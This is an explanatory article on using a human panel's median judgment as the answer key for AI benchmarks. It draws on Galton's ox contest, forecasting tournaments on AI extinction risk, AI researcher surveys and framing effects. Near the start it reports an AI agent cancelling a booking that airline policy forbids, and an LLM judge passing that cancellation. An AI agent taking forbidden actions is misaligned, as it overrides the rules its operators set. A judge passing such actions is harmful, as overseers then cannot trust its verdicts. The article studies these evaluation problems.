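# Using the median judgment of a human panel as the answer key for AI evaluation

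## What a panel-median label is and why evaluators use one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each item has a question or task, an entry in an answer key called the reference label, and a rule for scoring the system's answer against that label. For a sum, the label is a number that anyone can recalculate. For a longer task, it can be the outcome the system should produce. For example, tau2-bench tests AI agents on customer service for airlines and shops, and its software compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state recorded as correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes one conversation in which a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels the booking anyway, so the two database states differ and the agent fails the item.

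An airline that uses such an agent has no recorded end state for its real customers. Companies in that position use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and passes or fails the agent. The judge in Im's study passed the forbidden cancellation, which had gone smoothly and politely. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of 2,160 conversations. To check the automatic methods, Im had two people independently label 120 of the conversations.

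A dispute about a cancellation can at least be checked against the airline's written policy, but some questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree and no accepted check settles the answer at the time of evaluation. Whether a trade agreement will raise wages by 2040 is contested, and so is whether a chatbot's answer about the agreement leans to one side. An evaluator can leave such questions out, but then the benchmark covers only what is easy to mark. To include them, the evaluator has to get the label from people, by putting the question to a panel and reducing the panel's answers to a single value.

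### Eleven ratings and three ways to combine them

Suppose eleven people read a chatbot's answer on a political topic and rate its slant from 1 (far left) to 9 (far right), with 5 for no slant. Their ratings, in order, are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The panel median is the middle value of the panel's sorted responses to one question. Here that is the sixth rating, a 5, so the label is "no slant".

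The eleven ratings sum to 59, so their mean is 59 / 11, or about 5.36, which is slightly right of neutral. A majority vote gives no label, because no rating has more than two supporters and 4, 5 and 6 tie. If an evaluator groups the ratings into left, neutral and right, the counts are four, two and five, so "right" has the most votes, though not a majority. The same ratings therefore make the answer neutral by the median, very slightly right-leaning by the mean, and right-leaning by the grouped vote.

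The rules also differ in how they respond when the ratings change:

| Ratings | Median | Mean | Most frequent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5 | 5.36 | tie of 4, 5 and 6 |
| The 2 becomes a 1 | 5 | 5.27 | tie of 4, 5 and 6 |
| Everyone rates one point lower | 4 | 4.36 | tie of 3, 4 and 5 |

The median gives some protection against one unusual rater. If a rater becomes more extreme, the mean moves but the median doesn't, because the sixth rating in order is still a 5. The median doesn't protect against a bias the whole panel shares, which in this case shifts both the mean and the median by a full point.

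Evaluators also use the mean and the majority vote, and both have awkward cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automated graders, uses the raters' majority answer for most of its yes-or-no items. For graded items it uses the raters' mean, rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. In its sample of learners' essays, 46.8% of the means fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the rounding rule determined those labels. With an odd number of raters on a whole-number scale, the median is always a whole number that at least one rater chose.

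A vote among an even number of raters can end in a tie. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares a language model's labels for safety-related items with those of six human raters, who can split three to three on a yes-or-no question. Some items did end in a tie, so they had no unique reference label and were left out of the error counts. Among the remaining items, the language model labeled 73 as containing "actionable steps", compared with 30 in the human reference. Readers have only the six raters' judgments to help them decide which is wrong.

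*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses an even smaller panel, measuring LLM judges against the mean score of three people. On questions about health and finance, the correlation between two raters' task-quality scores averaged about 0.45, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together exactly. The average of three such raters is a usable but rough standard.

### Galton's argument and Galton's ox

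The case for the median goes back to Francis Galton's 1907 letter to *Nature*, *One Vote, One Value*, in which he considered how a jury should set damages or a society's council should set a grant. According to Karl Pearson's summary in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, each member has a figure in mind, and each ought to have the same authority as the others. Averaging the figures breaks that rule, because a member who names an absurd sum pulls the result further than a moderate colleague can. Pearson quotes Galton as saying that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The median also has the advantage that a majority would consider any other figure too high or too low.

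Six of the eleven raters would consider a verdict of 6 too high, and seven would consider 4 too low. Four would consider 5 too high and five would consider it too low, so neither group is a majority. The mean, 5.36, does worse than 5 because six of the eleven raters placed the answer below it.

A week after the letter, Galton published data in *Vox Populi* (1907). Competitors at a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the cards, set aside thirteen that were defective or illegible, and put the remaining 787 in order. The middle estimate was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, so the estimate was 9 lb, or 0.8%, too high. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb. Galton thought the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment than might have been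 expected".

Popular accounts of the contest usually give a different number, the mean. It was not in the original article. A reader named Hooker estimated it from Galton's table at 1,196 lb and pointed out that this was nearer the truth than the median. Galton's reply, *The Ballot-Box* (1907), gave the mean of all the cards as 1,197 lb. He declined to be drawn into the general quarrel between median and mean, but he did add a practical point: striking out any one value can shift the median by only half a place in the order, whereas in a small group it may change the mean a good deal. (Half a place is not always a small step on a coarse scale. Without the rater who gave a 2, the median of the other ten slant ratings is 5.5 and their mean 5.7, so the median has moved by more than the mean.)

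Wallis (2014) re-examined Galton's worksheets in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and that the organiser had reported the ox's weight as 1,197 lb. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft, noticed that his figures no longer added up, and then corrected the wrong one. With the right figures, the median was 11 lb too high and the mean had no error, so the best-known evidence for the accuracy of a crowd's median guess favours the mean.

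The guesses had a longer tail on the low side, which happened to pull the mean down to the true weight, but a single contest cannot show whether this would happen again. Galton defended the median as the verdict of a group whose members have equal votes, not on grounds of accuracy, so his argument would have held even if the crowd had been wrong by 200 lb. The contest adds a separate claim, that such a verdict can also be close to the truth, and Galton could make it only because someone eventually weighed the carcass. Contested questions do not yet have a known answer to check the median against, and may never have one.

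Galton had compared the average competitor to the average voter. F. H. Perry-Coste, a correspondent from Cornwall, objected that most entrants at such shows were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, so the result reflected the judgment of experts rather than the general public. Galton answered that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future cards include the competitor's occupation.

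### Three situations in which there is no key

Some questions have answers that are not yet known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark made up entirely of questions about future events, many of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until a question from one of these sites resolves, the organisers score a system by the squared difference between its probability and the site's crowd forecast from the day before. If the system says 70% and the crowd says 60%, the score is (0.70 − 0.60)², or 0.01, where lower is better. If the event then happens, the organisers replace the crowd's figure with 1, and the same forecast scores 0.09. The sites compute their crowd forecasts in various ways, and a market price is not a median, but the crowd forecast serves as a proxy label for an outcome that will be known later, as a panel median does elsewhere.

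Karger and colleagues justify substituting crowd forecasts for outcomes by arguing that the forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. That argument is reasonable for an event due next month but much weaker for one due in 2050, and long-range questions are where evaluators most need a substitute. ForecastBench also has questions drawn from statistical series, such as counts of armed conflict and share prices, with horizons of up to ten years. For those, the organisers wait for the data instead of using a crowd forecast. Waiting cannot settle a counterfactual question, such as how many people would have died in a pandemic under a different policy, because the outcome is never observed.

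In other cases, evaluators lack a test of a professional judgment. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. Patient outcomes could not serve as the answer key because physicians had rewritten the details of each case to protect identities, and no patient receives every treatment that a doctor might have chosen. The team instead listed the 4,249 actions that a doctor could plausibly take, and three board-certified physicians rated each one from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 or more meant that a doctor should recommend the action, 3 or less meant that a doctor should not, and anything in between meant that the answer was uncertain.

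The physicians mostly agreed: their three ratings stayed within a three-point band 95.5% of the time for actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. The team counted an error as severe only when all three physicians rated it severe. The study's main finding is that individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. These rates measure how far the models departed from what these physicians would advise, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and mainly reflect the habits of specialists at academic medical centres.

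Research funding has the same difficulty, and there is less agreement about what a number on the scale means. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates models' scores for funding proposals against those of expert panels. No experiment can establish that a proposal deserved a 4. The models gave higher marks on average than the experts did, so the study compared only how similarly models and experts ranked the proposals.

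Finally, a question may concern how people see a thing or what they value. The eleven slant ratings are of this kind if the evaluator wants to know how slanted readers find the answer. The panel's verdict is then an opinion label. The opinion is itself what the evaluator wants to measure, and there is no separate true value to check it against. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, draws this contrast with Galton's ox and gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that human annotators tagged with emotions in 2020. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Of its five annotators, one chose excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one admiration, one gratitude, and one approval and desire. Emotions have no natural order, so the evaluators could not take a median. The dataset's makers kept any emotion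 that at least two annotators had picked, so the comment's official label became "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

Under this rule, most annotators matched the official labels poorly when Kucharski held them out one at a time and compared their answers with those labels. A language model that the dataset's makers had trained on the labels matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski argues that the model had, at best, learned the researchers' rule for combining the annotators' answers. He does not take its score as a sign that it understood emotions better than people.

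## Deciding what the label stands for and who sits on the panel

The same number can be a proxy label in one benchmark and an opinion label in another. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An evaluator testing how well an AI system judges the danger would use 0.38% as a proxy label, because the outcome won't be known for decades. The same figure is an opinion label if the evaluator is testing how well the system knows what skilled forecasters think. If AI does cause extinction in 2060, 0.38% will look badly wrong as a proxy label, but it will still be the correct answer to what the median superforecaster thought in 2022.

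The evaluator has to decide what the label stands for before recruiting anyone, because proxy labels and opinion labels need different panels. For a proxy label, the best panel is the one whose median is likely to fall closest to the fact. Its members can all be retired meteorologists from the same town if they are good at the question. For an opinion label, the panel has to resemble the people whose opinion the evaluator wants to measure, and extra expertise can make it worse. Political scientists may notice slant that most voters would miss, so their median would be a poor measure of how voters see a chatbot's answer. The evaluator also has to say whose opinion the label should measure. It could be that of a country's adults, the chatbot's users, or each political camp separately if the aim is an answer that several camps approve of.

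Error also means something different for the two kinds of label. A proxy label's error is its distance from the fact, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong, while an opinion label's error is its distance from the median that the whole population would have given. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults would rate an answer's slant 4 and the other 40% would rate it 6. The correct opinion label is 4, even if a careful analysis of the text would support 6. If the people who say 6 are more willing to volunteer and make up 55% of the panel, the label will be 6. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would make the evaluator more confident in that label without correcting it.

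Some labels could be either a proxy for the truth or a record of opinion. For example, a later clinical trial might show that one of the actions recommended in the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues harms patients. If the benchmark's makers would then correct the key, they are using the physicians' ratings as a proxy for what helps patients. Otherwise, the key is a record of specialist opinion, and a model that departs from it may be giving better advice.

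### Five medians for one question

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, discussed both in teams and revised them. FRI offered prizes for good written reasons.

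FRI could not wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so for years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest earned the best scores. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce the world's population below 5,000. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates who had not taken part in the tournament. The medians for 2100 were:

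| Panel | People | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 29 | 3% |
| Surveyed college graduates | 912 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the top fifth by reciprocal score | 5 | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth by reciprocal score | 16 | 0.088% |

If one AI system answers 0.5% and another answers 2.5%, the first is closer to the superforecasters' median and the second is closer to the experts', so the choice of panel decides which system does better. Choosing within a group can matter even more. The expert median is about eight times the superforecaster median, but more than twelve times the median of the five experts with the best reciprocal scores. Dropout can also change the median. The 78 of 88 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had a median of 0.225% in their original tournament forecasts.

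Pooling the groups would not avoid the choice. A pool of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts would be three-quarters superforecasters only because FRI recruited more of them. If the 912 graduates joined with equal votes, they would make up almost nine-tenths of the pool.

The answers behind each median also vary widely. In the tournament's data, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a later analysis, reports that several superforecasters answered extinction questions with exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' answers lie between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 3% figure is the median of those 29 answers, and AI experts do not agree on it.

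Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. An evaluator therefore cannot count on longer discussion to produce an agreed label.

The disagreement affects some questions more than others. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. So a benchmark item about which risk should get the next dollar could have the same label whichever group sat on the panel.

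### Reasons to trust one panel over another

Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, and Hadshar adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But they earned that record mostly on political and economic questions with horizons of up to about two years. There is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects, to unprecedented events or to a date 78 years away.

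The experts know more about AI, but those who joined the tournament were an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project are more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues, and so more easily persuaded that extinction is likely, but nobody has tested this on the participants.

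How much recruitment matters depends on the kind of label. Experts who attended a meetup can still forecast accurately, so a proxy label could be sound even if the panel were unrepresentative. But unrepresentative recruitment would directly bias an opinion label for "what AI experts think". FRI acknowledges in its report that its volunteers do not represent the experts in their fields.

Reciprocal scores are another way to choose the panel. In both groups, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss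 forecasts together, so they could have done well on this measure without knowing any more about AI.

The graduates' 2% is close to the experts' 3%, but it adds little support, because the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that, on the record since 2022, the main groups were about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

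Waiting for the outcome will not help much either. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". If humanity is still here in 2100, the squared error of the 3% forecast will be 0.03², or 0.0009, and that of the 0.38% forecast about 0.00001. The lower forecast will score better, but both forecasts made survival far more likely than not, so the result will be little evidence of which was the better judgment.

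On this evidence, neither group has a strong enough claim to be the only panel. An evaluator who uses one of these medians should put the panel and the date in the label's name, as in "superforecaster median, October 2022". Scoring each system against both medians and reporting any change in the ranking would be better still.

### When the panel has no middle

Suppose 101 people rate the political slant of a chatbot's answer on the same nine-point scale as the eleven raters. Fifty-one give it a 2 and fifty give it an 8. The median is the 51st rating in order, which is a 2, so the label in the answer key is well to the left. If one person changes a 2 to an 8, the label moves well to the right. The mean hardly moves, from 4.97 to 5.03, but a label of about 5 would suggest that readers find the text neutral when none of them do.

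Galton's defence of the median still holds in a narrow sense, because only 50 of the 101 raters consider 2 too low, which is not a majority. But that result depends on a single person, and a new panel drawn from an evenly divided public would be as likely to have a median of 8 as of 2.

The effect on an AI system's score is large. The table compares two ways to score a system that rates the same text: by how far its rating is from the panel median, and by how far it is, on average, from all 101 ratings.

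| System's rating | Distance from median | The same, after one rater changes | Average distance from all ratings | The same, after one rater changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2.97 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 3.03 | 2.97 |

With the median as the key, a rating of 2 drops from a perfect score to nearly the worst possible one because one person in 101 changed their rating. When scored against the full set of ratings, all three answers do about equally badly, which is fair when the panel is so divided.

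A proxy label also depends on who sits on the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The median of a pool drawn from both groups would depend mainly on which group had more members, which is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

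Questions with only two possible answers have no middle answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle such questions when people disagree about them. They collected roughly 900 questions from ten datasets, on subjects including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems, social norms and personal taste. Where they had a record of people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% had chosen the same answer. For the six datasets without such a record, they relied on the type of question or the source's description of it. They accept that people may also disagree about which questions belong in the collection, and give "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" as an example.

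Five models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, took on three roles:

- As answer generators, they answered the question directly and could choose a neutral option.
- As judges, they assessed two short arguments, one for each side, either together or one at a time. A tie counted as neutral.
- As debaters, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

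The five models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. All five took sides much more often when they judged two arguments together, and in most subjects they also did so after a debate. When they scored the arguments one at a time, the results varied by subject. Even when they answered directly, their neutrality depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one set of controversial questions, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the prompt offered a neutral option and 31% when it did not.

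These models are now old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing a panel with an LLM judge, which may give a clear verdict on a question that divides people. Radharapu and colleagues could compare the judges with recorded human answers on moral dilemmas, disputes about what caused an event, and ambiguous inferences from short texts. On these questions, the judges that took sides more consistently also matched the split in human answers less closely.

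A tie is less clearly the right answer to these questions. The people who originally answered them had no "both" or "neutral" option, so an even split could come from a hundred people with firm views or a hundred who were guessing. In their comparison with human answers, Radharapu and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side. A judge that called every question a tie would therefore match an evenly divided panel perfectly, even though nobody on the panel could give that answer.

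### One label or the whole distribution

One response to split panels is to store all 101 ratings instead of reducing them to a single label, and to compare a system's answers with the whole distribution. The evaluator can then measure how closely the system matches the panel's split, which a single label does not allow. Radharapu and colleagues do this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they do not overlap. Against a panel that splits 50–50 between two answers, a system that always picks the same answer has a divergence of 0.31, while one that picks it 60% of the time has a divergence of less than 0.01.

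The main objection to using a distribution of judgments as the label is that some practical decisions need a single answer. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know which did better overall, and a government deciding how much to spend on a precaution needs a probability. A distribution also doesn't determine what a chatbot should say to a user. Radharapu and colleagues point out that countries differ on whether drinking alcohol is legal, and that a developer may well want its model to take a definite position in each region.

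These uses need a single number at the end, but they do not require the evaluator to throw away the disagreement on each item first. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a method that keeps it until the last step. Their model assumes that every item has a true level of correctness that nobody observes directly. From all the annotators' labels, it estimates how often each annotator reports each level when another is true, and then how probable each level is for each item. The system's credit for the item is

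credit = Σ (probability of a level × value of that level).

If "incorrect", "partly correct" and "correct" are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the answer earns 0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.6 credit. Each system's score is the average of its credits.

Bonagiri and colleagues compare their method with a majority vote, where the label of an item decided by one vote can change when a single annotator leaves. If two systems have close scores, that change can reverse their ranking. In simulations and on several sets of human ratings, their method produced more stable rankings.

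The method suits proxy labels better than opinion labels because a proxy label stands in for a hidden fact, and it makes sense to ask which annotators tend to miss that fact. If the evaluator instead wants to know how readers see a text, the 50 people who rated it 8 are reporting their view correctly, yet a model that assumes one true level would have to treat at least one of the two camps as mistaken.

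It is best to keep and publish every individual answer, whatever number the benchmark reports. This takes little effort, and outsiders could see how much the superforecasters disagreed only because FRI had released its data.

### A rule for divided items

An evaluator who uses medians needs a rule for items where the median is fragile, and should set the rule before scoring any system. Otherwise it is too easy to drop the items on which a favoured system did badly. The thresholds below are for a nine-point scale and are matters of judgment.

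The first check is whether a few people control the label. With the ratings in order, evaluators should compare the two that are a twentieth of the panel above and below the median, or one place above and below if the panel is small. If those ratings differ by more than two points, evaluators should exclude the item from any score based on the median. For the panel of 101, the 46th and 56th ratings are 2 and 8, so the item is excluded. The item rated by eleven people in the earlier example can be kept, because its fifth and seventh ratings are 5 and 6.

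A panel with 61 ratings of 2 and 40 of 8 would pass this check, although two-fifths of its members hold a very different view. The second check therefore flags any item where more than 30% of the panel are at least four points from the median. Flagged items are kept, with the distribution shown beside the label. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent check flags any item on which no more than 70% choose the same answer. That cut-off is rough on a small panel. If the public splits 80 to 20, a random panel of 25 will still fall below the cut-off about 11% of the time.

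The evaluator should compare forecasts of rare events by ratio rather than by percentage-point difference, because 0.1% and 1% are less than a percentage point apart but differ tenfold. When either of two panels could reasonably supply a proxy label, as with the experts and superforecasters, the evaluator should flag any item on which switching panels changes which system scores better.

Excluded opinion items can go into a separate test that scores systems against the distribution of the panel's answers. Excluded proxy items should stay in the published dataset, marked as unresolved, so that someone can score them if the facts become known. The evaluator should report how many items the rule removed, because a benchmark that drops most of the questions that divide the panel mainly tests systems on questions where people already agree.

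## Wording the question

Suppose half of a panel reads "How politically slanted is this answer?" and the other half reads "Is this answer politically balanced or slanted?", and both halves use the same nine-point scale. The first wording implies some slant, so people may look harder for it. If the two halves give different ratings for that reason, the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

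Other changes of wording alter the question itself. "How slanted would most voters find this answer?" asks raters to guess other people's views rather than give their own, so a rater can answer 5 to one question and 7 to the other without contradiction. A framing effect produces two labels for the same question, whereas a change of meaning creates two questions that each need their own label. It can be hard to tell which has happened, even after a large experiment.

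### How a change of wording moves the median

Let F(x) be the share of people who would answer x or lower under the original wording. The median, m, is the point where F(m) = 1/2. Let f(m) be the density of answers at the median, meaning the share of the panel per point of the scale near m.

Suppose a new wording raises the answers of a share p of the panel by a small amount d, and that these people are spread evenly through the panel. The share answering x or lower becomes

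(1 − p) F(x) + p F(x − d).

This equals 1/2 at about x = m + pd, so the median rises by about pd. If 40% of the raters raise their ratings by half a point, the median and the mean both rise by about 0.2.

A wording can also have a large effect on a few people. Suppose it carries a share q of the panel from below the median to well above it. Near the old median, the share answering x or lower drops from F(x) to F(x) − q. The new median is where F(x) used to be 1/2 + q, which is higher than m by about

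q / f(m).

If ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, the density near the median is about 20% of raters per point on the scale. If the wording moves 10% of raters from below the median to above it, the median rises by about 0.10 / 0.20, or half a point. If each of those raters went from 4 to 6, the mean would rise by only 0.2 points.

A change in wording moves the median further when few of the panel's answers lie near it. Forecasts of distant dates are often thinly spread. If only 1% of a panel names each year around the median, a wording that moves 10% of the panel from one side of the median to the other shifts it by ten years.

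The median still doesn't change when a new wording only makes some raters more extreme. But it can change when the wording moves ordinary raters from one side of the middle to the other, and Galton's protection against cranks doesn't cover that case. In the earlier example of eleven slant ratings, if the wording turns one of the 4s into a 7, the label rises from 5 to 6, while the mean rises only from 5.36 to 5.64.

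A larger panel doesn't fix this, just as it doesn't fix biased recruitment. With normally distributed ratings like those above, going from 100 raters to 10,000 cuts the median's standard error from about 0.25 to 0.025 but leaves the half-point shift unchanged.

### All tasks or all occupations

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the survey asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything:

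- **All tasks.** "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This version had 1,714 respondents.
- **All occupations.** An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when this is true of all occupations. This version had 774 respondents.

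Both versions included an instruction to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". The organisers gave each version to a random subset of the respondents, which survey researchers call a split-ballot test. Because chance alone decides who reads which version, a difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the versions.

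Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. These dates are the midpoints of an averaged distribution, though commentators often call them medians, and they can differ from the median of respondents' own 50% dates. An AI system that answered 2050 would be three years from the label for all tasks and 66 years from the label for all occupations.

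The order of the dates is also odd. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it seems they can do every job made up of those tasks, so the date for all tasks should not be earlier. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, but the versions differed in more than one word.

Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who expected a war or some other long interruption therefore had a reason to give a later date for occupations. This could explain most of the 69-year gap only if a large share of the researchers thought such an interruption likely.

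The preceding questions may matter more. People in the occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Thinking about such a hard case, which the tasks group was not asked to do, may have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

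The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also suggests, based on experience of testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The respondents' own examples of jobs that would be automated late give this only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

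Respondents may also have read the occupations question as asking when employers would replace their workers, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If people who study these surveys can misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

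The survey cannot separate these explanations because the noun, the instruction about disruption and the earlier questions all changed together. A better test would vary the three independently, using eight versions of the survey. Each version would have received about 311 of the 2,488 answers, and each change could have been tested by comparing the half of all answers given with it to the half given without it.

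Answers to a separate question give some reason to prefer the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant rate of progress, the median answer implied that human-level performance was another 19 years away, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. The comparison is limited, though, because each respondent judged only one area of AI rather than everything that "all occupations" covers.

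The gap has appeared in four rounds of the survey, starting with the 2016 round of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The latest round ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives that round's two forecast dates as 2042 and 2098, based on 1,580 respondents.

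| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

According to Portfolio, the organisers still find it unclear why the tasks and occupations questions produce different dates, though they think the different definitions and wordings may contribute. Between 2022 and 2023, the occupations date moved 48 years earlier and the tasks date moved 13 years earlier, so an evaluator could not convert one date into the other by subtracting a fixed number of years.

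The survey also asked about each milestone in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For all tasks, the first group reached 50% after 17 years and the second after 34. The event was identical in both versions, which makes this comparison easier to interpret. The difference is a framing effect, and it went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is more accurate. The organisers gave them equal weight, so the 2047 date is a compromise between the two.

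### How a few respondents can double the label

The same survey had three versions of a question about extinction. The plain version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. A reader commenting on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion of the results, pointed out that part of the difference between versions came from a 100-year limit in one of them.

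| Version | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The question about losing control describes only one way for AI to cause the disaster, so its probability should be no higher than that of the plain version. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the plain version. The share of respondents who answered 10% or above was only four percentage points higher, which could be chance with groups of this size. Because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes one half.

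The wording of the question affects how well an AI system appears to do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked 241 models from 33 developers the plain version. The median model answered 10.0%, twice the 5% given by the researchers who were asked the same question. If an evaluator had taken the answer key from the version about losing control, the models' median would have matched it exactly. It would also have matched the plain version's December 2024 median of 10%.

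An evaluator should give the AI system the same wording that the panel read, including any instructions and definitions. Otherwise the score reflects both the system's judgment and the difference in wording. If the panel answered several versions of the question, the system should answer each one.

### A disputed set of scenarios

A question can also influence people through the answers it offers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave its members three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for the general level of progress. On average, the experts expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

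A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that the survey's slowest scenario already assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The panel could not choose stagnation or modest improvements on the systems of 2025.

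The critic was worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to stay close to a value they have just seen. If "slow" means household robots, a panel member who expects very little progress may come to see that view as extreme and shift towards the middle. Someone with no firm view may also choose the middle option because the label "moderate" makes it sound sensible.

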